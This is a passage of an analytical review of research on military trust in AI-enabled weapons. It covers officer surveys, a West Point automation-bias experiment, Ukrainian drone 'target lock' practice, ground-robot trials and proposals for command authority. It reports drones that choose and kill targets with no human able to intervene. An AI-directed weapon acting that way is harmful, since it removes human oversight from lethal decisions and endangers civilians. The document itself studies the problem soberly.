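| Platform | In the air | On the ground or in space | No clear change | About 0.65 |
| Other countries using it | Saudi Arabia | China, Russia, France, Turkey or Israel | No clear change | About 0.65 |

The ninth attribute was the number of friendly soldiers saved. Average trust was lowest, at 0.58 (0.54–0.61), when the technology saved two or fewer.

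Lushenko reports the changes with standard errors. A rough calculation from the averages, treating them as independent, gives 95 per cent intervals of −0.13 to −0.05 for full autonomy and 0.06 to 0.16 for maximum precision. He describes the changes as shifts in the probability of trust, but the outcome is a rescaled rating, so it is safer to read them as fractions of the five-point scale. On that scale, full autonomy lowered trust by about 0.36 of a point.

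That penalty is modest. The average for fully autonomous technology was 0.59, or 3.4 out of 5, which is slightly above the midpoint, towards trust. In the table, the average fell below the midpoint only at the highest number of civilian deaths. Lushenko's figures fit lukewarm trust at least as well as they fit his conclusion that officers remain sceptical of AI.

The officers most trusted technology whose control was shared between a person and a machine, followed by manually operated technology and then fully autonomous technology. The effect of autonomy on trust also depended on the technology's purpose. Combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by an estimated 0.12, while combining shared control with protection or relaying communications raised it by about 0.11. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

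International regulation raised trust about as much as full autonomy lowered it. American regulation raised it nearly as much, with an average of 0.66, and the data are not enough to tell the two apart. The officers seem to have wanted some outside rules and cared less about who wrote them.

One officer commented that they distrusted any system that could kill more than a thousand civilians to save two soldiers or fewer, but would accept civilian deaths if at least as many American soldiers survived as a result. Their judgment depends on the ratio of civilian deaths to soldiers saved, which separate AMCEs for the two cannot capture because each averages over the other.

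### What a hundred officers can and cannot show

Nine ratings from one officer contain less information than single ratings from nine officers, since a suspicious officer tends to give low ratings throughout. Lushenko adjusts his standard errors for this. The width of his confidence intervals suggests that the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.06 between two levels of a three-level attribute. Each of the six countries appeared in fewer profiles, so a difference between countries would have to be nearly 0.09, as large as the effect of full autonomy, to have the same chance of detection. The evidence that officers do not care whether China uses the technology is therefore weak.

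The effects of combinations are harder still to estimate, because with three degrees of autonomy and at least four purposes, any one pairing appeared in about 70 ratings at most. Lushenko also accepts results at the 10 per cent level, at which about one in ten comparisons with no real effect will still appear to show one. One such result is his finding that officers who favour congressional approval of military AI trust it more. He did not randomise that opinion, so the result cannot show that approval by Congress would increase anyone's trust.

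He showed the officers the same scenario before and after the nine tasks to measure how consistently they answered, and their two answers matched 87 per cent of the time. He also used an attention check and looked at their completion times. He treated times as short as one minute as plausible, which is less than seven seconds for each nine-line profile, so the consistency of the answers is reassuring.

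Combining features at random also produced some odd technologies, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Lushenko argues that such surprises resemble the uncertainty of military planning. But the odd profiles count as much as the plausible ones in every average, so an army interested in a particular drone would do better to look at the profiles that resemble it.

Lushenko calls his sample a convenience sample and does not claim that it represents the American forces. He considers senior officers a hard test, because age and the conservatism of military organisations may incline them to distrust AI. That would strengthen a finding of trust but not one of scepticism, since people inclined to distrust AI would be expected to be sceptical.

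In November 2023 he gave the survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, who are preparing to become officers, and collected over 4,000 ratings. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if the systems contributed greatly to the mission. The cadets differ from the war college officers in both age and experience, so either could explain the gap.

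### Tactical and strategic decisions

*AI, trust, and the war room* presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether and how to fight a war. However, the officers rated machines on the ground, in the air or in space that carried out strikes and collected intelligence. In the earlier Modern War Institute article, Lushenko describes what appears to be the same survey as a study of partnership with machines on the battlefield. He expects attitudes to carry over from one level of decision to another, and invites anyone who disagrees to write scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. The conjoint experiment can't show whether attitudes carry over, because it never varied the level of decision.

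A separate experiment at the same colleges that month varied both the AI's use and its oversight. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) divided officers into five groups. Four read about AI used for tactical or strategic decisions under human or machine oversight, with one combination per group. The fifth read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

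Lushenko labels the four arrangements with terms from writing on future war. The table gives the changes he states, relative to the fifth group.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | "Centaur" warfare | "Minotaur" warfare: support about 6.5% higher |
| Strategic decisions | "Mosaic" warfare: trust 10.5% lower | "Singleton" warfare: trust 18.8% lower, support 18.3% lower |

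For strategic decisions, officers trusted the technology less under machine oversight than under human oversight. Average trust in both cases was significantly lower than in the fifth group, which was told nothing about the level of decision or the type of oversight. In a further analysis, only the difference for machine oversight remained significant. The fifth group may have been picturing a more modest technology, such as a drone with a camera.

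For tactical decisions, officers supported machine oversight more than any other arrangement. This is surprising because officers interviewed in Australia and Estonia wanted people to keep the decision to kill. The difference may be partly because "machine oversight" can mean more than one thing. Lushenko describes minotaur warfare as machines controlling humans in combat, for example by directing patrols, but he also uses machine oversight to mean that people have little or no say over targets. An officer could welcome software that coordinates patrols and still refuse to let it choose whom to shoot.

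Lushenko's article does not give group sizes or uncertainty intervals for the changes. Group size matters for a figure like 6.5 per cent. In a group of 20 with an average near 3, one officer answering 5 instead of 1 would raise the average by 0.2, or nearly 7 per cent.

### Support without trust

The officers who read about minotaur warfare supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it. Trusting the technology means believing it will work as expected, while supporting it means approving of its adoption. An officer may expect a drone to fail on one mission in ten and still want the Army to buy it, because the enemy has a similar one or because the Army would otherwise have to send a crew.

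Lushenko suggests that the officers expect such machines to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it, which senior leaders regard as decisive against a strong enemy. He also thinks officers may feel obliged to embrace a form of warfare that conflicts with their own preferences, because Army and Navy plans depend on it. Better test results might win over officers who have calculated that an unreliable drone is worth having, but would do less to persuade those who are only going along with the plan. The ratings alone cannot show how many officers are in each group.

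Officers who believed that the United States must follow when other countries adopt the technology also tended to trust it more. In the conjoint experiment, telling officers that China or Russia used a technology made no clear difference. These results are compatible because the first compares officers with different beliefs, while the second measures the effect of giving officers a piece of information.

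Armies risk treating approval of a system as a sign that people are ready to use it. Officers who endorse a purchase may later check every output so closely that the system saves no time. But some of the fighter pilots whom Weigand and Embacher interviewed would rely on a system whether or not they trusted it. Asking only whether people support a system would not reveal either problem.

### Advice about an aircraft

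Unlike Lushenko's officers, who rated imaginary machines, respondents in the *What is Human in Judgment?* experiment had to decide whether to take a machine's advice. In May 2025, the researchers emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 236 completed the task for a very small course bonus. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 18 to 25 who had attended university, drawn from an identical experiment with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. The comparison group's average age was 22, and the cadets' was about 23.

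Respondents judged from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they classified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five were easier. In some of the harder ones, an obstruction hid one of the three features completely.

After each answer, respondents usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained, and made the advice right or wrong at random. In a control condition, respondents learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

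| Share of answers changed after advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| From an algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| From an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| From an adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Overall, the cadets changed 6.5 per cent of their answers and the public 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, with no explanation for the discrepancy. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

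Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group. The cadets followed an adviser described as tested nearly twice as often as an untested one. The researchers read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life, because tested systems are usually more accurate. In this experiment, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, regardless of the description. The cadets had no way to know that, but it means they were responding to a reassuring label, which a supplier could also attach to a poor product.

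### How the researchers measured automation bias

The researchers counted it as automation bias when a respondent switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice. They used only the easier pictures, where respondents could check the features themselves. Cadets made such switches in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals appear to include rounds in which the algorithm was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

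Cadets were fairly clearly less likely to follow wrong advice, but how much less is uncertain because the estimate depends on only 20 mistakes by cadets. In the researchers' model, their odds of doing so were about 61 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 81 per cent lower.

The cadets' lower score also follows partly from their reluctance to change any answer. A respondent who ignored all advice would show no automation bias on this measure but would also miss every useful correction. The cadets were also more skilled. During practice, they classified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. With two possible answers, the public's result is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

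They suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on knowledge of and experience with AI. But they all attended one American academy, and 72 per cent were male. The public sample came from nine countries, was 43 per cent male and took part in 2022, before chatbots became common. Giving the same task to students at an ordinary American university in 2025 would have removed several of these differences.

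The study also reports that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure calls for caution because the 516 rounds are close to the number expected if the researchers had counted every easy round with algorithmic advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). If they did, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the algorithm and kept the answer would count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers note that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

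### Saying and doing

The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general index of trust in AI, 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed their answers on AI advice much less often. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the reverse was true of the public. In the adjusted model, beliefs about AI did not predict who would follow a wrong recommendation, so a questionnaire about trust would have been a poor way to identify those respondents.

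Lushenko's officers and the West Point cadets both seem to want evidence that a machine works. Higher precision was among the strongest influences on the officers' ratings, and a description of thorough testing affected the cadets' choices. Most people learn how far to rely on a tool by experiencing its failures, but neither experiment gave participants that experience.

The experiments also cover different stages of command. A general deciding whether to field a targeting program has time to consider its precision and the rules that govern it, and Lushenko's ratings may be a fair guide to that decision. A lieutenant with the program's recommendation on a screen is closer to the cadets' position. In approving the program, the general may be relying on the lieutenant to notice when it is wrong.

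### Whether a supervisor would catch the error

That assumption is contested. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that automation bias makes accidents, misjudgements and unintended escalation more likely. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that operators in a fast fight have the same information gaps as the system and far less capacity to process information, so expecting them to correct its errors reliably is optimistic.

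The cadets' behaviour partly supports the belief in human supervision. When they could check, they rarely gave up a correct answer for the algorithm's wrong one. But to catch an error, a supervisor must know the right answer as well as resist bad advice.

Suppose the algorithm misidentifies 100 aircraft, and cadets working alone are right 77 per cent of the time, as they were during practice. In 23 cases, the cadet will already have made the same mistake, and in about eight more, the cadet will switch from the right answer to the wrong one. About 31 of the 100 errors would therefore go uncorrected. This figure is only illustrative, since accuracy in the timed rounds may have differed from practice, but it suggests that most of the uncorrected errors would come from the cadets' own misjudgements. Better training in recognising aircraft might fix those misjudgements, whereas training people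 to be wary of machines would not.

The procedure also made supervision easier than it often is. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. An operator whose screen already shows a red box around a truck has no independent judgement to compare with it. Armies could copy the procedure by hiding the system's advice until the operator has entered a judgement, though this would take time and would not work for an incoming missile. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a threat because the machine raised no alarm.

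A supervisor can also introduce errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Higher stakes and harder pictures

West Point cadets who misidentified an aircraft lost nothing, since the bonus was for finishing. Lushenko likewise acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Higher stakes could lead frightened operators to rely more on the machine's answer or to refuse to act on it.

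*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, offers some evidence from a more realistic task. Its abstract, quoted by the security researcher Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made targeting decisions with a close replica of a real decision-support system. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and none of the automation bias that many people fear. The strikes were simulated, but the sample was more than eight times the size of the West Point one, and its members belonged to a force that has used AI to recommend targets in war.

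Other experiments suggest that the aid may matter little when people can see for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without software that labels objects. In simple scenes, where participants were confident in their own perception, the labels had no significant effect on their decisions. Such software is more useful to armies in smoke, at night or among hundreds of vehicles, where operators are also least able to tell when a label is wrong.

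Designers could try to help by having the software explain its recommendations. In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful assessment of the recommendations. The West Point researchers, drawing on earlier work, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. To tell which effect a display has, researchers would need to pair it with both right and wrong recommendations and count how often officers accept each.

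## What operators report from systems in use

The West Point cadets lost nothing if they followed bad advice, but a Ukrainian drone crew that does so may waste the drone or kill the wrong people. The tasks these crews give to software are therefore a stronger test of what soldiers elsewhere say they would delegate.

Two research institutes have interviewed people with this experience. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It appeared by March 2025, so it mainly describes the war up to the end of 2024. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers from the front, Ukrainian manufacturers, and Australian officials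 and specialists. These interviews lasted an hour at most and covered drone warfare in general, so autonomy was only one of many topics.

Molloy identifies participants only by number, which protects them but makes it hard to tell who is speaking from combat experience. Participant 30, who explains how drones navigate without satellites, also mentions "my company" and the jammers it makes. Participant 7, who insists that people still have to choose the targets, seems to be Australian.

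The word "autonomous" is as unclear at the front as in the surveys. CSIS found that Ukraine has no official definition of it and that Ukrainians often use it for any uncrewed system. In December 2024, for instance, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and small drones. The machines were uncrewed, but people steered them from a distance.

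### The last kilometre

Ukrainian drone pilots delegate the final approach to a target mainly because they expect to lose the radio link. They usually do this with a "target lock". A person finds and chooses the target, then marks it for the drone's guidance software, which steers the drone to keep the target in view and continues the approach even if the link fails.

UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays remarks that Dmytro Zhluktenko made to Business Insider in August 2026. Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from combat for Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, called a drone's ability to hit its target after losing the link to its operator "very useful". He gave the example of the Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a satellite terminal. A steep dive can turn its antenna away from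 the satellite, so the pilot may lose control at the critical moment even without jamming.

A pilot from the 58th brigade with the call sign Mex hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 km away, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which credits Reuters. Asked about hitting it without the guidance software, he said "Absolutely no way", according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*.

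CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that crews often needed one or two drones for a target instead of eight or nine. These figures roughly agree. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average, which is 6.7 at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. However, CSIS's sources included companies that make such software, and it adds that Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at a precise point on it.

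Molloy is more sceptical, describing drones with AI terminal guidance as immature and unreliable at scale. They were rare at first. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million that Ukraine built that year. By August 2026, UNIAN reported that many drones had a target lock, but its definition of target lock included simple preprogrammed guidance as well as AI, so the two accounts may not describe the same systems.

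Crews can also avoid jamming without delegating anything by using fibre-optic drones, which the pilot controls through a thin trailing cable until impact. Both sides have used these drones since March 2024, and by January 2026 they typically reached 15 to 25 km. The cable is heavy and catches on trees, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that these simpler drones dominated the battlefield while crews waited for better AI. Their popularity suggests that pilots hand over the final approach in order to hit the target, and would often be content to fly it themselves.

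### Approval before the link fails

In a Ukrainian strike crew, the commander decides whether to engage. If the drone uses target lock, the commander has to decide before its software takes over.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese retelling of a report from the front, describes one such strike. Reconnaissance had shown signs of a Russian drone crew moving into warehouses near Borysivka. Jamming had already prevented two pilots from hitting the target with ordinary drones. A third pilot, Lipa, and his navigator, Bober, received orders to attack with a semi-autonomous drone called the Bumblebee. Bober compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed the target. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch, and the drone dived. It lost contact with them near the ground but still hit the outside wall of a warehouse. Nobody knew whether it had injured anyone.

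Two people approved this attack, and under Directive 3000.09 the Bumblebee would probably count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target. But once the link failed, they could no longer call it off. How long a drone flies in that state depends partly on how far from the target it locks on. CSIS reports that recognition software used to work at 300 metres, but now averages 1 km in combat and reaches 2 km in ideal conditions. At 60 km/h, a speed one of Molloy's participants mentions for small drones, 300 metres takes 18 seconds and 1 km takes a minute. Locking on earlier gives the enemy less chance to jam the drone before it has a target. But if the link fails right after the lock, there is also more time for a bus to pull up beside the truck while nobody can stop the attack.

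Approval means much less if the operator chooses only an area. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026), an expert explains that an operator can guide a drone to the target's general location, and the drone can then search for and identify the target without a link. The expert warns that an error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. A drone used this way would be an autonomous weapon under the American directive, unlike the Bumblebee in Lipa's attack.

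It is hard to establish how often drones kill without human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones did so in a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, killing Russian soldiers. The evidence is more detailed for a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and its software then chose the target, most likely some propane tanks. The wreckage contained an Nvidia computer and no communication antenna, so nobody could have intervened during the flight. However, the investigators were from the opposing side and worked from debris, and it is not known what the Russian operators expected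 the drone to hit.

### More targets than people can check

Human approval could also weaken even when every link works, if software finds targets faster than people can review them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the Ukrainian program Avengers as an example. Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. One person working day and night would have about 50 seconds for each, but with twenty people always on duty, each asset could get nearly 17 minutes, so the weekly figure alone does not show that anyone is overwhelmed. The article warns that tired analysts may simply approve what the software finds. This is plausible, but the article cites no Ukrainian analysts who say it has happened.

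The article also describes the Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. Participant 38 in Molloy's study, whose brigade uses 14 kinds of interceptor, said that manufacturers were all working towards full autonomy but "are not there yet". The Octopus may be ahead of the models this brigade had, or the article may describe what the drone's designers intend. Either way, its targets are drones, so permission to attack them without approval would be little evidence of what commanders would allow against people.

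### Ground robots with distant drivers

Most of the ground robots in these accounts are uncrewed but not very autonomous. Molloy reports that uncrewed ground vehicles carried about 90 per cent of supplies on some parts of the front in 2025, including around Pokrovsk. People generally drive them remotely, and CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation on the ground. Molloy says the continual problems are keeping the link to the vehicle and manoeuvring over land.

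A soldier called Eugene, from the 92nd Assault Brigade, told CEPA that a UGV had evacuated a wounded man along an exposed road. He attributed the UGV's survival to luck and said that if his unit ran 100 such missions, "95 would fail", an offhand estimate for a very dangerous route. Trees and jamming interfered with the satellite link, so the unit also used Wi-Fi, fibre-optic lines and several radio networks.

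Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, writes that Ukrainian forces prefer to mount weapons on ground robots (UGVs) for assaults, because anyone who keeps firing from outside a prepared position is easy to hit. According to Molloy, a single UGV with a machine gun held a position for almost six weeks in late 2025, with reloading and maintenance every 48 hours. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian company has added AI to its armed robots to help operators detect people and movement at longer range. American soldiers surveyed in 2023 and 2024 preferred a similar role for software, helping the operator to look.

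### Ten days in the Norwegian snow

European armies are testing ground robots for more ambitious uses. In February 2026, the European Defence Agency held a ten-day trial of armed unmanned ground vehicles at a training area about 180 km north of Oslo, with companies, researchers and defence personnel from nine countries. In the trial's scenario, small armed vehicles move through a forest to defeat an intruder, shooting down enemy drones on the way, while a larger vehicle supports them with a mortar. One team controls all the vehicles from an armoured vehicle several kilometres away.

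According to FFI's *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, the participants demonstrated only parts of this scenario. They used autonomous and remotely operated vehicles, including one with a remotely controlled weapon and a drone-detection radar. FFI does not report how many people controlled each vehicle or who gave permission to fire. It lists the number of operators and safe firing by a remote gunner among the problems still to solve.

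Lieutenant Colonel Sven Bjerke of FFI said that interference disrupted the communication links during preparations, even though nobody was jamming them. Vehicles from different manufacturers had interfaces that did not fit the system controlling the operation, so the researchers had to build "bridges" between them. David Kolden, who coordinated the trial for FFI, said that people understood the same words differently and that mistakes persisted after long discussions.

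Bjerke thinks UGVs are already good enough for transport on fixed roads and routes. Off road, they have to find a way through and move fast enough to limit their exposure. He expects armies to use them for supply, surveillance and medical support before using them for combat. He describes the trial as a proof of concept for Norwegian winter conditions, but FFI gives no measurements of how snow affected the vehicles' driving or sensors. FFI and its industrial partners had an interest in the trial's success, so their admissions about communications and interfaces are more credible than a general claim that the vehicles worked.

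### Expected and actual delegation

The table sets some of the wishes and expectations from earlier studies beside practice in Ukraine.

| Function | What military respondents wanted or expected | What happens in the Ukrainian accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Swedish officers wanted software to do it | Software flies some drones without satellite navigation, but people drive most ground robots |
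| Recognising targets | American soldiers were fairly comfortable with AI doing this | Software marks possible targets and people check them |
| Final approach | American soldiers ranged from refusing lethal autonomy to letting AI engage | Software steers after a person has chosen the target |
| Decision to attack | Australian and Estonian officers wanted people to keep it | A person usually decides, sometimes before the link fails |

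Operators' accounts support the expectation that autonomous functions will reduce the pilot's work, but give little support for a reduction across the whole unit. A target lock removes the hardest part of the flying, and CSIS says that soldiers can learn to use autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. But someone has to check the locks, because the software makes mistakes. Volkov, a commander in the Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA that trees confuse it and that it sometimes mistakes glints in puddles for vehicles.

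The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* concludes that UGVs change the kinds of people a force needs but do not reduce its need for people. Units require drivers, communications specialists, repair crews, route planners and mission coordinators. The Estonian officers predicted something similar for autonomous systems. But people steer most of these robots, so the finding mainly shows how much labour is needed when the crew is removed from a vehicle, and better software might still save some of it. Having one person run many drones is also still largely a goal. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports over a hundred missions using software that lets a group of drones decide which strikes first, but the number of missions does not show how busy the operators were.

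Most Ukrainian accounts support the expectation that a person approves each strike, if approval given before the link fails counts. CSIS found that people still made the engagement decisions, and Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that the systems on the battlefield still largely had a human in the loop. If the investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia strike contradicts the expectation for at least one Russian weapon. In Ukraine, the reported test near Chasiv Yar would also be an exception. Armies have good reasons to keep such exceptions secret, so the small number of public cases is only weak evidence that exceptions are rare.

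The accounts offer little evidence on whether trust comes with experience, because none of them follows the same operators over time. Mex and Zhluktenko praise the target lock, while Volkov has learned where it fails. Together, their accounts suggest that experience makes trust more specific, so that a pilot might rely on the lock in an open field but double-check it near trees. That knowledge can go out of date quickly. Molloy notes that systems that had worked a few months earlier were no longer usable as the enemy adapted.

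Long experience does not always reassure people about the technology as a whole, either. Robert Brovdi, who has commanded Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces since June 2025, says in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* that "humanity is losing control" of AI in war. He could believe that and still expect a specific function, such as a target lock, to work.

The accounts probably also make the technology look more dependable than it is. Reporters tend to hear about memorable strikes, and are unlikely to have covered a crew that went back to fibre-optic cable after its new drone locked onto a puddle. Units that adopted a system early are also likely to include people who already believed in it. Manufacturers' statements are harder to correct for, because companies do not all exaggerate in the same direction. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the drone guidance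 company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy, since even Tesla had not made a self-driving car that people could be sure of. His company sells modules that help drones with human operators, so he too had a commercial interest in what he said. Matlack and Gill, in a report for the London School of Economics, call the staffing of uncrewed systems and the training of their operators "chronically under-researched".

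## Proposals for who holds authority and who answers

In the Ukrainian accounts, a person usually approves a strike before the radio link fails. Armies also have to decide what a machine may do once nobody can reach it, and who answers for the result. Officers, philosophers and engineers have proposed several ways to divide this authority and responsibility. A reader can check whether each proposal makes sense, but the proposals are not evidence of what soldiers want or whether a tired commander could make them work.

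### One casualty and one fallen tree

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional mission that is a good test for all of these arrangements. A loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a nearby soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, and the commander needs her other soldiers in the fight, so she sends the casualty to a field hospital on a UGV.

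The vehicle offers her three routes: a fast one over open ground, a slower one partly under trees, and a steep, well-hidden one that might use up its power. She picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. If a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the expected journey time, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do.

On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. Then it reaches a fallen tree. A detour adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message to the commander does not get through at first. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the message when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

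If the journey normally takes 40 minutes, the 5 per cent limit is two minutes, and the detour adds two minutes and 48 seconds. The casualty is stable, and most human drivers would probably have done the same. The mission is still a useful test because the order was incomplete. The commander told the vehicle to notify her, but not whether to wait for an answer or what to do if no message got through. She also left it unclear whether the delay from the dust counts towards the 5 per cent.

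### Treating the machine as a subordinate

Mission command seems to suit this mission, since the commander set a purpose and limits and left the driving to the vehicle. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) recommends the same approach for weapons. Michael was a US Air Force major studying at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies. The Army's seven principles of mission command are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders but within the commander's intent. Michael argues that a commander's willingness to accept risk, expressed in her intent and orders, should determine how much initiative a weapon gets.

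Michael describes weapons as having a short or a long "tether" to a person. An operator works closely with a weapon on a short tether and supplies the judgement, so developers do not have to program the commander's intent into it. A weapon on a long tether operates for long periods with little oversight, and developers have to program in the intent, the mission orders, the rules of engagement and the law. The less people can intervene, the more testing Michael wants before a weapon enters service.

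Michael treats the length of the tether as set by policy and design, but in the casualty mission, losing the link changes it halfway through. If the developers built the vehicle for a short tether, they may not have programmed it to weigh a delay against concealment. Michael insists that the commander remains the ultimate decision-maker, which makes her answerable for the detour but does not help the vehicle choose between delay and concealment.

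Michael expects trust to grow through shared experience, and cites a survey by Macdonald and Schneider of American personnel who direct air strikes from the ground. Respondents considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. As with the Estonians who had worked with UGVs, the preference may have come before the experience.

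Bunker (2020) assessed the same seven principles in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* and was more doubtful. According to a summary by the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), which published the paper, Bunker objects that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". Hepworth and colleagues reassess six of his seven ratings and change four.

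| Principle | Does it apply to machines? (Bunker, 2020) | Hepworth and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |

Hepworth and colleagues base their more generous ratings on recent advances in AI, a literature review and the performance of their fictional vehicle. The vehicle's performance is not evidence, because they wrote the story in which it succeeds. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet measured, or even defined, what a machine understands. That is hard to reconcile with a "yes" for shared understanding, even if they only mean that the vehicle has a working model of the mission.

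The fallen tree is a fairly easy test of a subordinate's judgement. It would be harder if the detour went through a farmyard where a family was sheltering. A corporal at the wheel would realise that driving a military vehicle through the yard might draw fire onto the family, even though the commander had never mentioned farms. He might wait, find another way or ask two passing soldiers to help him drag the tree aside. An autonomous vehicle can take the family into account only if its sensors can detect them and somebody has instructed it to do so.

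The two "yes" ratings also oversimplify risk acceptance. A machine can calculate a risk and act on the result, but in this mission the casualty bears the risk. Unlike the vehicle, a corporal would share the danger and answer for his choice afterwards, which gives the commander some reason to trust him with it.

Treating machines as subordinates may also lead soldiers to see loyalty where there is none. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software makes it favour familiar data. The soldiers could easily think it has bonded with him and treat it like a military dog. Hepworth and colleagues still propose giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what each one is suitable for. A rank could help a commander remember which vehicles may choose their own routes, but it could also encourage soldiers to think the vehicles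 are loyal.

### Decisions signed in advance

An army could instead try to make the difficult decisions before the vehicle leaves. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), a book chapter with the same main title as the later paper, proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide.

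Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, is mainly concerned with time. People cannot follow a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds or watch every member of a swarm, and they stop paying attention to an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. Devitt therefore wants commanders to rehearse with the system in simulation, with fast operations slowed down and slow ones sped up until a person can think through each decision. The commander decides what the system may do in each situation together with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience, and the commander signs the result.

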